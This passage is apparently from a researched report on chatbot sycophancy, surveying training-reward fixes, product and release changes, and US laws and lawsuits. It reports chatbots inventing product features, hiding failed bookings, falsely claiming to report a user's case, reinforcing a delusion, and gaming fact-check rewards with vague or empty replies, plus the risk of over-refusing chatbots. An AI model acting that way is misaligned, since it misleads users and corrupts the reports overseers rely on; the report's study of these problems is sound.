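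The proof assumes that each reply has its own leaning about the answer, that these leanings are independent draws from the model's overall belief, and that sycophantic replies are not affected by them. It also assumes that each reply comes with the best possible prediction of how the whole group, including the sycophantic replies, will answer. Even under these assumptions, the proof shows only which replies score higher, not that training will succeed. "Honest" here means faithful to the model's own belief, so a model with a firm misconception would keep it.

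The main experiment used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, adding the user's opinion changed 23% of its answers. The table compares the new reward with two methods that use correct answers. In the synthetic-data method, developers fine-tune the model on examples where the user's opinion has no bearing on the correct answer.

| Training method | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Change in accuracy when the user gives an opinion |
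|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 points |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 points |

When the user gave no opinion, accuracy after the truth-serum training was 2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. The method took about 80 times as much computing as using synthetic data, so it makes sense mainly where correct answers are unavailable.

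The results are less convincing for other models. In the same test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size barely changed or got slightly worse under the standard instructions. Phi-3 improved, but as training continued it eventually collapsed into giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion. The researchers used the correct answers to pick an earlier version. In a second test, with repeated objections, all five models held their positions for longer.

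The theorem may not explain why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as using the full reward, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the reply's answer. All the scored answers were choices between two options, so it is unclear how the method would affect ordinary conversation or users' approval.

### Rating replies after the consequences

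People often rate a reply before they know whether it was good advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating by simulating what happens next. In its version of the online shop, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something. The customer then learns whether the product has the required feature before comparing the service with that in another conversation. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

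The chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcome. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the value of their purchases, while training on delayed ratings raised both. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. The one trained on delayed ratings said that none of the options had it.

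Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether they had bought the right product. In the table, value is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Value | Regret rate |
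|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Immediate approval fell by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A company comparing the two chatbots by ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen almost no difference and might have picked the one that misled its customers.

Some of the benefit carried over to tasks outside the shop. The average score on a general hallucination test rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but a measure of sycophancy fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

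The method depends on how well the simulator predicts consequences. This is easy for a shopping question, because the product list shows whether a television has 8K. If someone asks whether to stop their knee exercises, the simulator has to predict whether the pain will return. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot can't make the forecast more optimistic if the simulator never sees the conversation. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that the knee will recover, training will still reward bad advice. Personal conflicts are even harder to predict, because the outcome depends on another person about whom neither model has direct information.

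### Rewarding checked facts

A developer can also reward replies for agreeing with sources instead of with people. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, collected real users' requests for factual information and found up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a second model compared each reply with passages from these pages. A reply earned 1 point if the passages contradicted nothing in it and 0 otherwise.

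They compared this all-or-nothing reward with two others on Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model. One was an AI judge's rating of overall quality, and the other, VeriScore, was the share of claims that the sources supported. The last column shows the share of AlpacaEval comparisons the model won, according to an AI judge that imitates human preferences.

| Reward | False claims in long replies | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
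|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Rewarding overall quality made long replies slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points out of 10. Using VeriScore as the reward improved accuracy, but the model learned to raise its score with irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong. Its AlpacaEval score also fell sharply.

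The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and lowered predicted approval only slightly. Biographies shrank from 30 claims to 14 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model mostly left out claims it had been getting wrong. However, when Chen and colleagues relaxed the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model earned reward by giving short, uninformative replies.

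Like other ways of checking claims, this reward doesn't catch vague phrases or flattery that contains no false statement. An invented claim would also get the full reward if the retrieved pages didn't cover its subject.

Checking is also slow. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), VeriScore can take several minutes to check a single reply. Chen and colleagues check the whole reply at once, which made training two to four times as fast. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance. *KnowRL* (2025) also checks the facts in the model's written reasoning against a knowledge base.

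### Rewarding "I don't know"

Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. A chatbot could get the maximum reward by never answering, but the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this. Suppose that before training, a chatbot answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, answers it wrongly 8% of the time, and declines 2% of the time. It answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time, answers it wrongly 90% of the time, and declines 8% of the time. Strong training removes almost all the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to "I don't know" the same for each question. The chatbot then answers the easy question correctly 98% of the time and declines the hard one 80% of the time.

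Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern on a set of questions about obscure facts. The trained model declined to answer 55% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When they told it to guess anyway, it was right about as often as before (20.6%, compared with 20.2%), so it had not lost knowledge. However, it gave somewhat fewer correct answers when it was free to decline.

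Other ways of rewarding abstention can fail badly, including the benchmark scoring that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake. *KARL* (2026) describes why this can go wrong in training that compares replies to the same question with each other. Early on, many hard questions get only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores higher on them, and the chatbot abstains more and more. Once every reply to a question is "I don't know", they all get the same score and the chatbot learns nothing further from that question.

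Developers can adjust the reward for abstaining so that models give fewer wrong answers without declining too many questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a training method for chatbots that search the web. The method gives a model less credit for declining a question it can often answer, and reduces the credit further if the model declines too many questions overall.

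Another approach is to have the chatbot always answer but state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours rewarding correctness and deducting points in proportion to the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the deduction is half the Brier score, and the chatbot has a 30% chance of being right. It earns 0.195 points on average if it states 30% confidence, but only 0.015 if it states 90%. The analysis shows that correctness has to count for more than the Brier score. Otherwise, a chatbot might do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

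Users may not like a chatbot that has been taught to abstain, since the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues disliked refusals more than factual errors. A company that then trains the chatbot on users' ratings could therefore undo some of the improvement.

### Discounting unreliable raters

Instead of replacing human ratings, a developer could give less weight to raters who are often wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, do this with occasional spot-checks, for which the developer already knows the correct score. After each check, a rater's weight is multiplied by

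e^(−η · error)

where error is the difference between the rater's score and the correct one, and η determines how quickly the system loses trust.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters reward flattery and are off by 0.9 on each spot-check, while the other 20 are off by 0.1. If η is 0.5, ten checks reduce the first group's share of the total weight from 80% to 7%. Methods that follow the majority would also reward flattery. Ghasemi and Crowley confirmed this in simulations where 80% of the raters were biased, but their own method still learned the right behaviour.

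None of these simulations involved a language model. In one, software had to cross a grid without stepping in lava while most raters praised it for visiting a worthless square. In another, most raters penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. The method also can't recover the truth if every rater is biased.

The main difficulty with using spot-checks for chatbots is that they have to resemble the ratings that matter. A person may reliably reject false statements about capital cities but still give a thumbs-up to any reply that takes their side in a quarrel. Most chatbot users also rate too few replies for a company to check each user, so spot-checks are better suited to paid annotators.

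### How the methods compare

The experiments used different models and tests, so their results don't provide a ranking. The methods also need different things and have different weaknesses.

| Change to the reward | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise agreement | A way to detect agreement with false beliefs | Contradicting users who are right |
| Reward surprisingly common answers | A fixed set of possible answers and a lot of computing | Preserving the model's own misconceptions |
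| Delay the rating | A simulator that predicts consequences | Rewarding advice that suits the simulator's mistakes |
| Check facts | Sources that cover the claims | Vague or uninformative replies |
| Reward abstention | Questions with known answers | Declining too often |
| Discount unreliable raters | Spot-checks and some honest raters | Missing bias on subjects without checks |

For questions that sources can settle, training with checked facts has the best evidence, because Chen and colleagues greatly reduced errors this way with little loss of predicted approval. Delayed ratings could catch misleading omissions that fact-checking misses. For example, if a chatbot leaves out a phone's slow network, the customer would discover it after buying the phone. Neither method helps much when someone asks whether a quarrel was their partner's fault. A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is also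 difficult to apply there, because nobody has established which beliefs are false.

### Use in deployed chatbots

xAI and OpenAI have described using rewards of these kinds for public products. xAI penalised sycophancy when training Grok 4.20, and OpenAI rewards correct answers. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term usefulness resembles a delayed rating, but it has not said that it simulates consequences.

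Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, deployed advice chatbots such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus learned from immediate ratings. Companies may have changed their methods since then. It is also hard to tell from a chatbot's behaviour how its developers trained it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guesses much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A reward for abstaining could explain the difference, but so could other changes between the models.

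## Which changes to products, release rules and laws have been made or proposed?

A company can make a chatbot's answers more reliable without changing the rewards used to train it. It can give the model sources to consult, limit what it remembers, or refuse to release a version that flatters people. American states have also begun to regulate chatbots, though most of their new laws protect only children.

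### Search, citations and tool results

When a chatbot searches the web, its software copies passages from the results into the model's input. The model can base its answer on these passages, and it links to the pages so the user can check the answer.

Supplying a source doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The shop assistant in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment had the product list in its input but invented features after training on customers' satisfaction. Links can also make an unsupported claim look credible. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search products. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. Products that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations,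 though four products are too few to establish a pattern.

Later products had similar problems. In a 2025 Nature Communications study of medical questions, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its statements. The same year, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Companies have since replaced these models, so current rates may be lower.

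An app can show users some facts directly instead of relying on the model to report them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to hide failed bookings because users saw only its message. A travel app could display the booking tool's error next to the chatbot's reply, so that users could see when it falsely reported success.

### Breaks, fresh conversations and second opinions

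OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A break gives the user time to think or talk to a friend, but there is little evidence on how often users do either. If the user resumes the same conversation afterwards, any false claims made earlier are still in the chatbot's input.

Starting a new conversation with memory switched off removes the claim. It may also make the chatbot less agreeable, because memory profiles increased agreement for most of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. But the user then has to repeat useful details, such as an allergy.

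People can also describe their idea to a different chatbot in a fresh conversation and ask what is wrong with the idea. Allan Brooks, the user whom ChatGPT misled for nearly a month, began to doubt his discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini and got the reply that it was almost certainly false. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reported this in The New York Times in August 2025, also had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue his original ChatGPT conversation from several points. Both gave replies that supported the delusion, much as ChatGPT had. In this case, at least, starting a fresh conversation seems to have mattered more than changing the model.

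Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own models when it gave them real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic (*Protecting the well-being of our users*, December 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 stopped the sycophancy in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

Some people present the idea as somebody else's to keep the second chatbot from flattering them. But if they also say they are sceptical, the chatbot may agree with their scepticism. It is safer to ask for the best arguments on both sides and check any facts those arguments rely on.

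### Adler's recommendations

ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it was reporting his case to OpenAI. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler therefore recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features, regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly, and including this kind of honesty in the company's principles for product behaviour. He mentions that another distressed user, who later died, believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

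The feature list is a simple way to base an answer on evidence, and it is easy to test. A company could add a real reporting function to the list in half of the test conversations and check whether the chatbot offers to report a problem only in that half.

Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams properly. He accepts that this is difficult, because OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and many support workers are not equipped to help people in crisis. Support teams could use automatic flags, like those in Brooks's case, to decide which reports to read first.

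### Release rules

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

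The first part of this promise addresses OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, when it gave good A/B results more weight than testers' doubts. But OpenAI did not say how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell when it has broken the promise.

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card, its August 2025 safety report on the model. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are better evidence than a statement of intent, but OpenAI designed the tests itself, and they don't measure whether claims are true.

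A company can publish a worse sycophancy score and still release the model. xAI released Grok 4.1 in 2025 even though its model card reported a much higher sycophancy rate than Grok 4's.

### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI said in August 2025 that time spent is not its main concern, and its Model Spec tells the model not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about engagement. It says Claude should not flatter people or actively optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about them is.

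Both documents describe how the model should behave, but they don't show which rewards the company used or how it chose between versions. A model could have no instruction to seek engagement and still be the version that brought users back most often.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so readers can't compare the two companies' results to decide whose chatbot is less sycophantic.

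Chai and the Meta team behind CharacterFlywheel are more open about wanting engagement. In November 2025, Character.AI, another companion app, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The restriction did not change what the company optimised for.

None of these companies has published figures on how accuracy changes as the weight on approval or engagement increases.

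### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chai. The Attorneys General (2025) define sycophancy as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. They blame it partly on giving RLHF too much influence, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and cite OpenAI's account of the April update.

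Their definition of "delusional output" is much broader than the psychiatric term. It covers anything false or likely to mislead, so it would include both a wrong birthday and a chatbot's claim to be in love with the user.

The letter's 16 demands include that companies test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, publish the results, allow outside audits, and recall products they can't fix. Companies should also "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and evaluate managers on safety as well as growth. Both changes would affect how companies choose between a model that performs well in A/B tests and one that testers trust.

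Some of the demands would probably help less. Permanent on-screen warnings may not protect people much, because in simulations of delusional spirals, even perfectly rational users were sometimes misled after a warning. The letter also asks companies to train everyone who provides RLHF feedback about sycophancy. Companies could train paid annotators, but not the millions of users who press a thumbs-up button.

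The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter created no new legal duties, though it warned that failing to act might break existing state laws.

### California's laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and must tell users the chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. As passed, the law also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

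According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an earlier draft would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final text has no such rule and doesn't address accuracy.

In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. OpenAI supported the law. The time limits directly restrict one kind of engagement, but they don't reduce how much a chatbot can flatter teenagers within the permitted time.

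### New York's ban on flattering children

New York already required companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that restricts how chatbots talk to minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), the bill behind the law, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Three of them bear directly on engagement optimisation:

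- replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user";
- the use of personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- replies that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

The bill covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, not only companion apps. It exempts chatbots that can discuss only a limited subject, such as a company's own products, so it probably wouldn't stop the phone shop's chatbot from flattering younger customers. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

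This is the clearest legal restriction on sycophancy described here, but it has gaps. The rule on engagement applies only when engagement overrides safety guardrails, so a company may still train its model on users' thumbs-up ratings. None of the twelve rules requires answers to be true, so a general chatbot could wrongly tell a 15-year-old that a phone supports 5G without breaking any of them, as long as it did not flatter the user.

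The limit on old information would prevent a chatbot from building a profile of a child's opinions so that it can agree with them. Read literally, it would also prevent the chatbot from considering that the child had mentioned self-harm the day before.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they produce replies. Their answers could reveal more about engagement optimisation than the companies have published voluntarily.

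The FTC's report on the chatbot industry was still forthcoming in June 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it could give legislators the evidence they need (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). At least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors by then, according to MLex (2026).

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a separate policy statement on chatbot accuracy for users of all ages. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its chatbot's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The proposal is partly aimed at state laws that, in the FTC's view, force companies to alter answers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), it covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", generally excludes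 hallucinations caused by technical limits, and allows companies to reduce their risk through prominent disclosure.

Engagement could count as one of those "other objectives", so the FTC's reasoning would seem to apply if a company advertised accurate answers but secretly trained its chatbot to maximise return visits. A false answer that a chatbot learned from thumbs-up ratings is a harder case, because the company chose the reward but didn't intend the error. Companies could also comply by disclosing that they optimise for engagement, without changing the answers.

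### The lawsuits

Lawsuits can address conduct that the new laws don't cover. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states say that OpenAI deceived adults as well as harming children. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

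The states had recently succeeded with similar complaints about social media. Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Florida had sued OpenAI first, in June. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* says the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while putting growth ahead of safety, and of failing to warn users about behavioural addiction and cognitive decline. British Columbia sued in September, and there are dozens of private suits, many over suicides.

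These allegations are unproven. To show that engagement training caused a particular harmful reply, a plaintiff would need a controlled comparison that researchers also lack. A claim that OpenAI marketed the product misleadingly may not require such a comparison, because it concerns what the company promised and knew.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Engagement design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Everyone | Asks companies to separate revenue from safety decisions | Asks for tests of false and misleading outputs |
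| California SB 243 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Break reminders for minors only | No |
| California SB 1119 | Minors | Time limits | No |
| New York's 2026 law | Minors | Bans flattery and some uses of personal information | No general rule |
| FTC proposal | Everyone | Possibly, if undisclosed | Covers deliberate steering, generally not hallucinations |
| Lawsuits by eight states and Florida | Everyone | Alleged | Alleged |

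None of the new American statutes in the table requires a chatbot's answers to adults to be based on evidence. The European Union's AI Act, which does apply to adults, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might not cover a chatbot that has merely learned to agree too often.

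### Freedom to choose a warm chatbot

Many adults want a warm chatbot, as the petitions to keep GPT-4o showed. They can reasonably object that nobody else should decide how a chatbot talks to them. New York's law lets adults use the banned features, but only after the company has checked their age. An adult who wants an affectionate chatbot may therefore have to give up some privacy, although the bill requires at least one age-check method that preserves anonymity or doesn't rely on government identification.

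The usual objection to letting users choose a chatbot's personality is that they can't choose freely if they don't know what they are giving up. Users in several experiments considered sycophantic chatbots objective, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more factual errors. This is a good reason to tell users about the loss of accuracy, but not to remove the choice. A company that offers several personalities could publish an error rate for each.

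A ban on flattery may also address the wrong part of the problem. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts changed people's attitudes more than validation did. A chatbot could stop praising its users and still show them only the evidence that supports their views.

### The risk of a preachy chatbot

A company worried about a $25,000 penalty may train its chatbot to contradict people or lecture them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that parts of New York's law are too vague to show "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might wonder whether praising a student's correct solution to an equation counts as flattery.

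Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains why that model did best at correcting sycophantic conversations, but Anthropic also found that the pushback could feel excessive.

Regulators could reduce this risk by defining sycophancy as agreement that the evidence doesn't justify, and by testing chatbots with users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

### Free speech and conflicting state laws

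Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the First Amendment protects shaping a chatbot's answers as a form of editing. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated a platform's choice of content as protected editorial discretion. He also objects that the FTC doesn't identify a single deceived consumer in its proposal.

His argument is strong when a company deliberately gives its chatbot a point of view, as with the Catholic chatbot he discusses, but weaker for engagement optimisation. In *Moody*, the Court expressly declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' online behaviour, and a chatbot trained on predicted thumbs-ups is closer to such a feed than to a newspaper. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected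 speech. Fentonmiller approves of action against companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do, so an agency could avoid much of the dispute by checking specific advertised claims about accuracy.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of moral panic and conflicting rules, now that state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Transparency would help researchers, who can't measure the effect of an engagement reward without knowing that a company used one. But most of the harm she would target is to children, and parental controls wouldn't protect an adult like Brooks.
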